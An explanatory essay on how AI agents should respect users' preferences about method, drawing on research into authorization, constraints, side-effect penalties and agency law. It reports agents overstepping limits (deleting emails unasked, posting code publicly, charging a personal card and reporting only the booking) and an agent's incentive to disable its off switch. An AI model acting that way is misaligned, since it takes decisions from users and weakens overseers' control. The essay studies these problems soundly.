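# Achieving the user's goal and respecting how the user wants it achieved: AI systems and preferences about method

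## Goals, methods and who decides

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over several steps by using tools such as email, files, a web browser or a command line. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists scheduling meetings, booking flights, buying groceries and running computer code among the jobs for such systems. A person who gives an agent a job states a goal and usually also has wishes about how the agent reaches it, such as which accounts it uses, how much it spends, what it leaves alone and which choices it brings back to them. The goal and these wishes are usually compatible. When they conflict, it matters whether designers have built the agent to serve only the goal or the wishes as well.

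Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, describe a mild case. Emily asks her agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list of recommendations, but it has also archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Emily checks the mailbox at once and finds that the archived threads were low priority, the deleted emails were promotions, and she has lost nothing important.

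Zhang and colleagues say that something went wrong, but on another respectable view little or nothing did. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a minimal conception of alignment, "task reliability", on which an AI system is aligned when it reliably executes the tasks its users give it. Emily asked for suggestions and got good ones. A defender of task reliability could still fault the agent by reading the word "suggest" as part of the task, but the task would then include a rule about who does the deleting.

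Ordinary people also disagree about whether an agent should take an action the user didn't ask for. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) uses pairs of short scenarios in which an agent is about to take the same action and only the user's request differs. In one pair, the agent is about to move a meeting. The user asked for that in one scenario, but in the other asked the agent to review tomorrow's calendar for conflicts and report back. Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios, and 80.6% of their votes were for going ahead when the user had asked for the action, compared with 52.8% when the user had asked for something narrower. Three students are a small sample, but their votes show that not everyone treats the lack of a request as decisive. The ten AI models in the same study were much stricter about unrequested actions, at least when they only had to judge an action shown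 to them.

### Four things a user may specify

Part of the difficulty is that "what Emily wanted" can cover four different things.

| What the user specifies | In the email task | Where a breach would show |
|---|---|---|
| The result | A list of messages she could archive or delete | In the list |
| A constraint on the result | No client messages on the list, and at most fifty entries | In the list |
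| The method | Read senders and subject lines only; open no attachments; send nothing to an outside service | In the record of the agent's steps |
| A decision that stays with the user | Emily picks which messages go | In the record of who chose |

Someone who reads only the finished list can check the result and the constraint on it, but cannot tell whether the agent opened the attachments or has already deleted half of what it recommends deleting.

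How a task is done and who makes the decisions are easy to confuse, but an agent can get one right and the other wrong. The agent could delete promotions just as Emily would have, by moving them to a trash folder from which she can restore them, and still make a choice she meant to keep for herself. Or it could leave every deletion to her but read attachments she wanted left shut. The line between method and result is also not always clear. Pochampally gives the instruction "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder" and compares moving a thumbnail to the trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, with deleting it permanently. The folder looks equally tidy either way. Whether recoverability is part of the result or the method depends on how the user would describe what she asked for.

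An agent's authorized scope is the set of actions and decisions that its user has given it authority to take. This scope is often narrower than what the agent is technically able to do. Emily's agent, for example, needs access to her mailbox to read her email, and the same access may let it delete messages. Older software sets this boundary with explicit permission settings, but Zhang and colleagues point out that agents get most of their authority from ordinary sentences, which are vague. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) adds that people who delegate this way hand over considerable authority about how the work is done, along with the work itself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes in its definition of delegation the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, and clear specifications of roles and boundaries.

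To test agents, Zhang and colleagues define the boundary as an "authorization contract" (I, C, O). I is the user's instruction, C is a set of criteria for completing the task, and O is a set of actions outside the assignment. A run counts as complete if it meets at least one criterion in C, and as out of authorization if it contains at least one action in O. Because the two judgments are independent, a run can pass one and fail the other, as Emily's agent did. The scheme cannot detect oversteps that nobody thought to list in O.

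Other researchers describe much the same behaviour as overeagerness. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) classes it as an authorization problem, separate from failures of capability, which fits Emily's case, since her agent sorted the mail competently. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, define it as going beyond what a reasonable user would expect while trying to achieve the user's goals. In one of their tests, which is close to Emily's request, a simulated programmer asks only "how" and "why" questions, such as why a piece of code is slow, and the researchers check whether the agent does anything beyond reading. But a particular user may be stricter or more relaxed than the reasonable user in their definition. Emily might be delighted to find the promotions gone, while a colleague might not want the agent to open his mail at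 all.

### Specification, process and evaluation

Several later papers take their vocabulary for this subject from *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), which first circulated in 2023. The paper starts from a change in how people use computers. Users of conventional software pick an operation, such as deleting a word or opening a web address, and the program performs it, whereas users of current AI describe an outcome and the system works out the operations. The cycle still has three steps (the user's request, the system's execution and the user's assessment of the output), and Terry and colleagues define a kind of alignment for each. Their running example is a user who asks a coding assistant to "Write a TODO app".

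*Specification alignment* is agreement on what to produce. If a user asks for an app without specifying the programming language, platform or features, the assistant might reply that it will write one in JavaScript and HTML that lets people add and delete items, and the user can confirm or correct that. The assistant may also have to tell the user that it cannot write in the language she wants. The term covers only how the assistant interprets the request, so an image generator that makes a flawless photograph but omits a detail the user asked for has low specification alignment.

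*Process alignment* is agreement on how to produce the result. In the example, the assistant describes which code libraries and coding styles it will use. Terry and colleagues divide process alignment into two parts, which the 2023 version labelled means alignment and control alignment. Means alignment covers which sources the system may draw on, which paid services it may call, and whether it computes on the user's machine or in the cloud. Control alignment covers the user's power to steer the work, which also requires being able to see it. They give partial credit to GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant, for an option that blocks suggestions matching public code. They rate Midjourney's "chaos" setting, which changes how varied the image generator's pictures are, lower as a control because the interface doesn't indicate what a given value will do.

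*Evaluation alignment*, called "evaluation support" in the earlier version, means helping the user judge the output. Terry and colleagues distinguish verifying that the output meets the user's objectives from understanding the output, which is harder. For the to-do app, running the code in an isolated test environment helps the user verify it, while comments or a diagram help the user understand it.

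Terry and colleagues match each kind of alignment with a gulf, a term they take from Donald Norman's work on design. Norman described a gulf of execution (working out how to tell a system what one wants) and a gulf of evaluation (working out what state the system is in). The Process Gulf is the difference between how a person would reach an outcome and how the AI reaches it, including the different representations each uses. For example, some image generators start from statistical noise and refine it step by step, unlike a human painter. Terry and colleagues suspect that closing this gulf fully will require large advances in understanding what neural networks compute internally.

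They do offer a way around it, the *surrogate process*, which is a simpler, controllable version of the real process. The system often reconstructs it after producing its output. Their example is a spreadsheet tool by Liu and colleagues that turns a request into code, hides the code, and translates it into plain-language steps. The user can change these steps, and the tool generates new code from the edited steps.

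For Emily the Process Gulf is narrow, because she knows what deleting an email is and a plain log of the agent's actions would tell her nearly everything she needs. Her problem is that an agent's intermediate steps change things in the world, and those changes remain even if she throws the output away. This is less apparent in the examples of images and code. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) extends the framework to agents and restates process alignment as the question of when an agent should act, ask, defer or pause. In its example, a user asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The company payment account has expired, so the agent pays with the user's personal card, which is saved on the booking page, and reports only that the flight is booked. The agent has treated permission to book as permission to choose who pays. Under the original definition, this is a disagreement about how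 the agent did the job, but *SPEAR* shows that it is also a disagreement about who should have decided how to pay.

Terry and colleagues think it is often quicker to act and then correct when a mistake would do little harm, and they don't want the user and the system to have to agree on everything in advance. When an action is costly, unsafe or irreversible, they think the user should be able to check beforehand how the system has interpreted the request.

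### Rules, approvals and overrides

Agreement on process can come before the work, during it or after it, and the user's controls divide along roughly the same lines.

A standing rule is a preference about method that the user sets in advance for later tasks, such as "never delete". Long and Chilton give a permissive example: "Book flights under $400 without asking me each time." *DoubleAgents* (2025) presents a system in which users refine such rules as they go, including policies for coordinating with other people, the tone of emails and when the agent stops. Standing rules save effort, but they can remain in force after the reasons for them no longer apply. Long and Chilton imagine a user who allows the agent to use the personal card "this time", then agrees each time the agent proposes it again, until lending the company money has become routine.

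A runtime approval is a yes-or-no decision about one action just before the agent takes it. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a system that compares each operation with the user's task and opens a permission dialog whenever an operation deviates from it, so that the user makes the final decision. Pochampally's scenarios distinguish asking for approval from asking for information. An agent that asks which of two files named final_report.pdf the user means is missing a fact, whereas one that asks whether it may permanently delete a file may lack only permission.

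A user overrides an agent by stopping, changing or taking over what it is doing, or by reversing what it has done. Emily could have restored her promotions from the trash, if that is where they went. Overriding depends on the user noticing in time, which is why Bansal and colleagues want users to be able to monitor an agent and correct misunderstandings before it does something that can't be undone.

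Process-based supervision sounds similar, but it concerns how developers build and train a system. In 2022 Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, contrasted it with optimising a system end to end on final results. Under process-based supervision, designers break a task into steps that people can understand and supervise the reasoning at each step. In Ought's example, a literature review, the system clarifies the question, searches for papers, checks each study's population, design and risk of bias, discards the studies that fail, and summarises the rest. The appeal is that people can trust such a system on tasks where the true outcome is unavailable or decades off, and that it has no outcome measure to game. Training on intermediate steps is now ordinary practice, and *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) counts it among the standard tools of alignment. The developers,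 or the system itself, choose these steps because they judge them sound, whereas honouring a user's method means following the steps that the user picked, even if they are unsound. Either kind of training could produce an agent that follows all of Emily's rules or one that empties her trash without asking.

### Why a user might mind

Emily could object to the deletions on three grounds, which lead to different conclusions in a case like hers, where the result was good but she didn't want it achieved that way.

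She may care about method because it makes a good result more likely. If the agent only makes suggestions, she has a chance to catch the contract it mistook for a promotion. On this view, the agent took a risk that happened to cause no harm. She can still object that the same behaviour, repeated across a hundred inboxes, could make someone lose something important. If testing showed that the agent sorts mail better than she does, this objection would disappear. It might even reverse, since insisting on a personal review would then make the result worse.

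She may instead care because the method affects other people or other things she values. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent whose user wants it to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult a forum. The agent reports the correct fix, but it has posted sensitive code publicly on the forum through the user's account. The user can learn very little about this kind of harm from the fix itself, so she has to check what else the method affected. If it did no harm, she no longer has this reason to object. Archiving Emily's threads seems to have been harmless in this way, but if they had been in a mailbox she shares with her team, colleagues might have lost track of work in progress.

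Emily may also want to make the decision herself. Terry and colleagues note that people often want to keep a sense of agency over what they make with AI, particularly in art, and that the person who asked for the to-do app might prefer to write some of the code to learn. The learner is a mixed case, since learning is also a result. If Emily wants to decide, the deletions were wrong even if she would have deleted the same emails. The agent needed to ask her, because better judgment about which emails to delete would still have left her out of the decision.

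Zhang and colleagues take this last position, that exceeding the scope is a transgression whether or not harm follows. Yet some of their reasons concern consequences. They say that unauthorized action erodes the user's sense of control and damages trust, and that at work the user may have to answer for what the agent did. The loss of trust and of felt control happens only if Emily finds out. If the agent had deleted three promotions and she never noticed, the argument that it overstepped would have to rest simply on the choice being hers. The law of agency, which Zhang and colleagues also cite, is closer to that argument because it defines an agent as someone who acts on another's behalf and subject to the other's control.

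Most users who object will hold some mixture of the three, and a quick way to tell how much each one matters is to ask what would make the objection go away. Evidence that the agent is accurate answers a worry about results, and evidence that nobody else lost anything answers a worry about side effects. If Emily is still annoyed after hearing both, she wanted to make the decision herself, and only a rule, a question or an override can give her that. Safety tests that score an agent by the harm it causes will miss this kind of annoyance. Zhang and colleagues built theirs to record the overstep itself, and found one in roughly a fifth of runs.

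## Can a preference about method be written into the goal?

A sceptic can reject the distinction drawn so far between the goal and the method. If Emily minds the agent deleting her emails, the sceptic argues, then her goal was a list of messages she could delete, with the deleting left to her, and the agent failed to achieve it. The same argument applies to any preference about method, so an agent that optimised only for the goal would respect the method too, as long as someone had stated the goal in full.

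The logic is sound, and economists have terms for it. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Amartya Sen (1997) separates a *culmination outcome*, the final state of affairs, from a *comprehensive outcome*, which also includes how that state came about and who chose. In one of his examples, a garden party has one very comfortable chair. A guest may be delighted if the host steers him to it, yet refuse to rush for it himself. The culmination outcome is the same if he ends up in the chair either way, but he prefers the comprehensive outcome in which the host leads him there. Sen doesn't treat this guest as irrational. He argues that a theory of maximising behaviour can accommodate preferences about how a choice is made and who makes it, if the theory gives up some of the regularities that standard models of choice assume.

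In decision theory, the sceptic's move changes the input of the utility function. A utility function over end states assigns a number to the final situation, u(s_T), while one over histories assigns a number to the whole sequence of situations and actions, u(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T). If the agent suggests deleting three promotions and Emily deletes them, her mailbox ends up exactly as it would if the agent had deleted them unasked. Only a function over histories can assign the two cases different numbers, unless the end state includes a log of who did what, which amounts to a history.

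But once utility can depend on the whole history, any behaviour maximises some utility function, because a function can assign 1 to the history the agent produced and 0 to every other. An agent that emptied Emily's inbox and an agent that never opened it are both perfect optimisers of some function. "Optimise only for the goal" therefore rules nothing out until someone specifies how the user ranks the possible histories, which is the original question about method.

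There are also far too many histories to rank one by one. An agent with ten possible actions at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences of actions. For this reason, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) doubt in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that rewards based on arbitrary histories are a reasonable target for learning. Emily may not have a complete ranking, either. Sen points out that people often have to choose before they have finished making up their minds, which he calls decisional inescapability. Emily has probably never considered whether an agent may unsubscribe her from mailing lists, but a complete utility function over histories has to assign a value to every history in which it does.

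A user can realistically supply only a short description that covers many histories at once, such as "open no attachments". The designer then has to decide how to combine it with the goal.

### A price or a limit

Much of the formal work uses a *Markov decision process*, a model with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A *policy* assigns an action to each state, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. To represent a method preference, the designer can add a cost c, which might be 1 whenever the agent opens an attachment and 0 otherwise.

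A penalty subtracts this cost from the reward at a fixed rate λ, so the agent maximises task value minus λ times the violations:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · c(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

A hard constraint leaves the reward alone and caps the cost. The result is a *constrained Markov decision process*, which *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) defines along these lines:

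maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here E is the expected value, γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight, and d is the most cost the user will tolerate.

To see the difference, suppose Emily's agent can compile its list from subject lines (route A, worth 10) or make a better list by opening attachments she told it to leave shut (route B, worth 13). Opening them counts as one violation, and the constraint sets d at zero.

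| Case | Route A | Route B after the penalty | Penalty selects | Constraint selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B worth 13, λ = 2 | 10 | 11 | B | A |
| B worth 13, λ = 4 | 10 | 9 | A | A |
| B worth 15, λ = 4 | 10 | 11 | B | A |

The penalty keeps the agent on route A only while λ is larger than the gap in value between the two routes, which varies by task. The gap may also widen as agents improve, if more capable agents can get more out of the attachments. Emily didn't mean that the agent could use her attachments whenever doing so added more than 4 in value, but a penalty of 4 allows this.

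Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make much the same complaint about how developers train neural networks. Developers often add a requirement to the training objective with a fixed coefficient. The coefficient sets the trade-off between the requirement and performance, but does not specify how far the trained model will comply. In one illustration, at least half of a network's parameters must be zero, and finding a coefficient that roughly achieves this takes seven full training runs.

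Sometimes no penalty coefficient gives the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The right answer is x = arcsin ε, at the limit. The penalised version minimises cos x + c · sin x. With c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. With c above 1, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no value of c puts the minimum at arcsin ε. In the email example, by contrast, a large enough λ would at least have kept the agent on route A.

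They also make a point about accountability that applies to users. Emily can check "The agent opened no attachments" against a log, but she has no way to check "The agent weighed attachments at 4." A developer who lowers the 4 to a 3 can also describe the change as routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues limit their argument to requirements that aren't negotiable, but many method preferences are. If a traveller would rather go by train, but not if it adds three hours, a penalty on other transport represents that trade-off better than a ban. Similarly, a user who said "no paid services" might gladly spend a dollar to save a day's work, but an agent under a strict constraint won't compare the two. The choice of encoding therefore depends on whether the user meant a preference that can be traded off or a firm limit, and the wording of a request often doesn't make that clear.

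Even a constraint may be weaker than it looks, because the formula above limits only the *expected* cost. If d is 0.05 and opening the attachments has a cost of 1, the agent can open them in one run out of twenty and still comply. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a stricter version, which requires the total cost to stay under the threshold with probability 1. The two versions are equivalent when costs are never negative and the threshold is zero, because any chance of a violation would raise the expected cost above zero. They differ when the constraint is a budget. An agent limited to an average of $400 per flight can book one at $700 if the others are cheap, which is probably not what the user had in mind. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also distinguishes cumulative constraints, which apply to a total, from instantaneous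 ones, which must hold at every step. A spending cap is naturally cumulative, and "never delete" is instantaneous.

Now suppose that route A is closed, perhaps because the mail server hides the subject lines. Stopping is worth 0. With the penalty of 4, route B still nets 9, so the agent takes it, and λ would have to exceed 13 for stopping to score higher. With the constraint, the problem has no solution unless stopping is an option. The formula then doesn't determine what the software does next, and a badly designed program might choose the least bad violation. The designer therefore has to make sure the agent is always permitted to stop and report that no permitted route exists. A good report would mention route B and what it would gain, so that Emily can lift the limit if she likes. The agent should also check for a permitted route before it starts, because stopping halfway can do damage,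 for instance if it has cancelled a meeting and found no new slot.

### What a step-by-step reward cannot capture

Penalties and constraints of this kind both score each step separately and add up the scores. Some preferences about method concern how the steps fit together, and such a sum can fail to capture them.

Abel and colleagues studied this in general form. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and tries to convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward function. The reward is *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state), never on what happened earlier. They define a task in three ways:

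- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should score above every other policy;
- a partial ordering of policies, in which Alice might mark some as great, some as good and some as bad, and leave the rest unranked;
- a partial ordering of trajectories, which are the actual sequences of states and actions.

Trajectory orderings come closest to a user's wishes about method because they can include details of how Bob reaches a goal. In one example from the paper, Bob must safely reach the goal within thirty steps or else settle for a subgoal within twenty. Abel and colleagues prove that, for each of the three definitions, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward function captures.

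One example from Abel and colleagues has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. A domestic version shows why a reward can't capture this requirement. Emily wants her agent to back up two folders with two storage services, X and Y, and doesn't want either company to hold both folders. The acceptable plans are XY and YX, and the unacceptable ones are XX and YY. The reward for a plan is the reward for the first choice plus the reward for the second. The combined total for XY and YX includes each of the four possible step rewards exactly once, and so does the combined total for XX and YY. The two totals are equal whatever the rewards are, so XY and YX cannot both score higher than both XX and YY. Abel and colleagues also mention a more familiar case, a robot on a grid that may move in any direction but should always move in the same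 one.

The result is only a limited problem, because it depends on what the state includes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that the restriction applies to rewards that are Markov with respect to the same state space. If the state also records which service took the first folder, Alice can solve the problem by rewarding a different choice for the second. Recording one extra fact takes little memory, but an agent that had to remember everything that might matter to a user would again face the 10²⁰ histories.

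Other formalisms build in the memory or do without it. A *reward machine* is a small automaton that tracks which stage a task has reached and gives reward based on that stage. *Linear temporal logic* is a language for statements about sequences, using terms such as "always" and "eventually". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that both can produce some orderings of policies that Markov rewards cannot, and that Markov rewards can produce an ordering that temporal logic cannot. Another option is to use several reward signals at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that, for any set of deterministic policies, some such combination can characterise it. In the backup example, one signal could count the uses of X and another the uses of Y, with each count required to equal one.

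It is hard to tell how often ordinary preferences run into this limit, because users don't pick their rules at random and the experiments used random sets of acceptable policies. Abel and colleagues drew these sets in tiny environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly every setting a Markov reward could express only some of them. The share it could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Another of their theorems applies more directly to standing rules. It shows that a task may be expressible in each of two environments separately even though no single reward function expresses it in both. Alice therefore has to know where Bob will be working, whereas a user who sets a standing rule wants it to hold in places she hasn't thought of. For finite environments, Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward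 function or establish that none exists.

### Conditions on the path

Researchers in automated planning took a more direct approach and let the user write conditions on how the goal is reached. PDDL is the standard language for describing planning problems in the field's international competitions, and Gerevini and Long's *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* extended it for the fifth competition. In the earlier language, a plan was valid if its final state satisfied the goal, whereas in PDDL3 the entire sequence of states has to satisfy it. This puts Sen's step from culmination to comprehensive outcome in a form that a computer can process.

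The new operators include *always*, *sometime*, *at-most-once*, *within* (for deadlines) and *sometime-before*. The user can impose a condition as a hard limit, which every valid plan must meet, or label it a preference and give its violation a weight. Emily's request might look like this:

```
(:goal (list-delivered))

(:constraints (and
  (forall (?m - message)
    (always (not (attachment-opened ?m))))
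  (forall (?m - message)
    (sometime-before (deleted ?m) (approved ?m)))
  (forall (?m - message)
    (preference unread
      (always (not (body-read ?m)))))))

(:metric minimize
  (+ (total-time) (* 5 (is-violated unread))))
```

The first condition forbids ever opening an attachment. The second allows a message to be deleted only if Emily approved it in an earlier state. The third is Emily's preference that the agent not read the body of a message, and each one it reads counts as much as five extra units of time.

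Because the preference sits inside the "forall", the planner counts every message whose body the agent reads. If Emily had put the "forall" inside the preference, the penalty would be 5 whether the agent read one message or a hundred. Gerevini and Long also restrict the conditions to states, so a rule about an action works only if the action leaves a trace in the state. Someone has to define a fact such as "attachment-opened" and make sure that opening an attachment makes it permanently true. The rule misses any act that nobody has represented, much as Zhang and colleagues' tests miss any overstep that nobody listed.

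The weights bring back the trouble with penalties. In a test problem about trucks buying goods at markets, Gerevini and Long judge that the way the planner achieves the goals generally matters less than achieving them. They accordingly give most path preferences weights of 1 to 3, against 4 to 12 for the goals. Two preferences about the order in which goods go into storage get 13, because in that problem the balance between the goods is very important. Gerevini and Long chose all of these numbers by hand. They admit that it is particularly tricky to make a preference always take priority over a running cost such as time, since the weight has to exceed any cost that could possibly arise. One trick is to minimise

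violations of C + (1 − 1/total time)

For plans that last at least one unit of time, the bracket stays below 1, so a single violation of C outweighs any delay, and time only breaks ties. This is very close to a hard limit, except that when every available plan violates C, the planner returns the quickest one instead of reporting that it found no valid plan.

PDDL3 also allows constraints in the file that describes the domain, which many problems can share. Gerevini and Long suggest using this for legal constraints and operating procedures, and a standing rule would fit there too. The reference site planning.wiki rates planners' support for constraints as medium and the use of constraints as low. Developers of current AI models mostly write their rules in ordinary prose, which is far easier to produce but much harder to check.

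### Penalties for side effects

All of these encodings need someone to state the preference, but users leave most of their preferences unstated. To cover the unstated ones, some researchers have looked for a generic penalty that would discourage the agent from changing more than the task requires.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, introduce the idea with two errands. An agent crossing a room could save a little time by walking through a vase, and an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Both acts are irreversible, and only the first is unwanted. A fixed constraint against irreversible change would protect the vase but forbid the omelette however much the user wanted one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use a penalty, so that a large reward for the omelette can outweigh it and a few seconds saved cannot. At each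 step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

A poorly chosen baseline can give the agent bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it. In one small simulated world, it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. If the baseline is the world as it would have been without the agent, the agent has a reason to undo its own work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step removes both incentives, provided that the comparison also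 includes delayed effects.

For the deviation, *relative reachability* measures how much harder the agent has made it to get to other states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is already in state x, and with discounting it falls as the number of steps needed to reach x rises. The formula averages the losses over all |S| states. A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, but it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

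*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its real one and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Qᵢ(s, a) is the value the agent could still obtain under auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything the user cares about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and five were enough to discourage side effects. They attribute this to overlap in what goals depend on. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves vases. They present the method as a substitute for constraints when designers can't specify everything that matters.

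Both papers tested their methods in grid worlds with a handful of objects. But Emily would have a larger problem even if the methods scaled up. Suppose the agent archives a thread that it could restore in one step. If reachability ignores the number of steps, every state that was reachable before is still reachable, so the penalty is zero. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the simpler measure gives 0.01 for the archived thread and 1 for a permanent deletion. A penalty strong enough to prevent the archiving would probably prevent most useful work as well. The calculation also assumes that the agent could undo the change, which doesn't help a user who doesn't know about it.

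If the model of the world contains only the mailbox, the penalty also doesn't depend on whether Emily agreed, because deleting a message with or without her approval leads to the same state. A generic penalty can give some protection against harms to results and to other people that a user forgot to mention, but it can't substitute for Emily's wish to make the decision herself, because nothing in it refers to her.

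### Who may change the rules

Suppose someone correctly records all of Emily's preferences in a file on Monday, each in a suitable form. On Tuesday she decides that promotions can go without her approval, or that the agent should stay out of the mailbox she shares with her team. Monday's file doesn't give her the authority to make that change, and the new instruction may be a mistake according to Monday's ranking. Perfectly predicting Tuesday's preferences wouldn't solve this, because an agent that acted on the prediction before she decided would have made the decision without her.

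The sceptic can try to write this into the goal too, by giving the highest value to histories in which the agent follows Emily's latest instruction. That would be a sensible addition, but unlike "open no attachments", it depends on facts that the formula doesn't fix, such as which messages count as instructions from Emily and whether her manager can overrule her. It also gives the agent an incentive to nudge Emily towards instructions that are easy to follow, since that could raise its score.

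Turner and colleagues met a version of this problem. Their penalty counts gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses, because an agent that expects its operators to switch it off could disable the switch and keep abilities it was about to lose. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. They want the designers to remain able to correct the agent's goal, and the agent to remain able to pursue the corrected goal. The basic version of their method still failed the test they built for this, because it compared outcomes only one step ahead and the shutdown came later. Their remedy was a version that planned several steps ahead.

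The email file has the same weak point. In it, "approved" is an ordinary fact, so a planner will use any available action that makes it true. Somebody has to ensure that only Emily can make it true, and that she can also reopen the file and change the rules. Researchers have used the off-switch game to model the further question of whether an agent should still defer to her when it has good evidence that she is wrong.

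## When should a system follow the user's method?

Suppose a programmer, Ravi, asks an agent to fix a crash in a program he maintains. He tells it to change one function at a time and run all the tests after each change. This will take two hours, whereas the agent could rewrite the faulty module in ten minutes. Both ways would leave him with a working program, nobody is waiting for it, and the extra computing time costs almost nothing. Ravi hasn't said why he wants it done his way, and the agent has good evidence that its own way is better.

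Before encoding Ravi's instruction as a penalty or a firm limit, a designer has to decide how much weight the instruction should have when the agent thinks it is a mistake.

### Reasons to do it the user's way

One reason is personal autonomy, a person's capacity to set and pursue their own ends. In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagines a machine that can give people any experience they want while they float in a tank. He thinks people have good reasons not to plug in for life, including that they want to do certain things and not just feel as though they had. Someone could answer this by making the results real, so he also imagines a *result machine*, which produces in the world any result its user would have produced. A user who wanted to write a novel would get a real one that other people could read. Nozick finds "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing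 thing about all these machines.

An agent that served only the stated goal would be a modest version of Nozick's result machine. But Nozick gives that machine only a few sentences, and most people are glad to have a machine do their laundry. In 1989 he also allowed that a limited time on the experience machine might be acceptable. So his argument doesn't show that Ravi ought to do his own debugging, but it does give a reason to let Ravi choose which parts of the work remain his, and he chose one when he named a method. Letting him reject the finished work is not a full substitute. As *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) puts it, a user who keeps the final choice over whether to use what an AI has made does not control the action it carries out just by having that choice.

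The law of agency, which puts an agent under the control of the person it acts for, also favours following the user's method. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from an influential summary of American common law, calls that person the principal and requires the agent to follow all the principal's lawful instructions about the work. The rule has no exception for instructions the agent considers inefficient. The principal can usually revoke the agent's authority at any time, even if they agreed otherwise.

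How far this control extends to method varies. The Ninth Circuit's *Agent and Principal*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, describes every agent as subject to the principal's right to control "the manner and means" of the work. The American Law Institute uses that phrase only for employees, so other agents may have more freedom. It also holds employers liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. This suggests a reason for the control, since Ravi has a claim to decide how the program changes if he has to answer for it.

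Principals rarely spell out everything, so the law gives agents some discretion. In an example from *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), a manager tells an assistant at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, and then picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably had *implied authority* to do this, because a reasonable person in the same position could have believed that the manager would agree. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares an agent's authority to a specification in computer science, with implied authority covering what the specification leaves out. If the manager had named a courier, as Ravi has, there would have been no gap to fill.

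Agency law does not bind software directly. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* calls it a mistake to equate a software agent with a human one, and recommends agency law to designers only as an analogy. Unlike software, a human agent consents to the relationship and can be sued for breaking its rules. The analogy is still useful because courts have spent a long time working out what an agent may do when the instructions don't cover a situation.

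The last reason is local knowledge. Ravi may know that another team's program depends on an odd behaviour of the faulty module that none of the tests cover. A rewrite that passed every test could break that program. In a footnote to *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) make the general point that even a robot that knew a person's utility function exactly could choose a disastrous action if it lacked a key fact that the person had. Unlike autonomy, local knowledge matters only for its effect on results, so this reason would no longer apply if Ravi told the agent everything relevant. But he may not realise which facts are relevant.

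### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to following users' methods is that they can produce worse results. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of people saving for retirement. Most people dislike risk, and if they picked every investment themselves, they would probably choose safe ones and end up with much less money. In figures the paper reproduces from the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 in a hypothetical conservative portfolio grows to $389,519 between 1970 and 2014, compared with $892,028 in an aggressive one.

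However, in the same figures, the aggressive portfolio's largest loss was 44.4%, against 14% for the conservative one. An investor who chose the conservative portfolio gave up money but faced a smaller loss, and whether that was worth it depends partly on how she feels about seeing her savings fall by nearly half. If she cares only about the final sum, the adviser can show her the figures and let her change her mind. The objection is stronger when the user can't follow the evidence or has no time to look at it, but then she can also ask someone else to choose.

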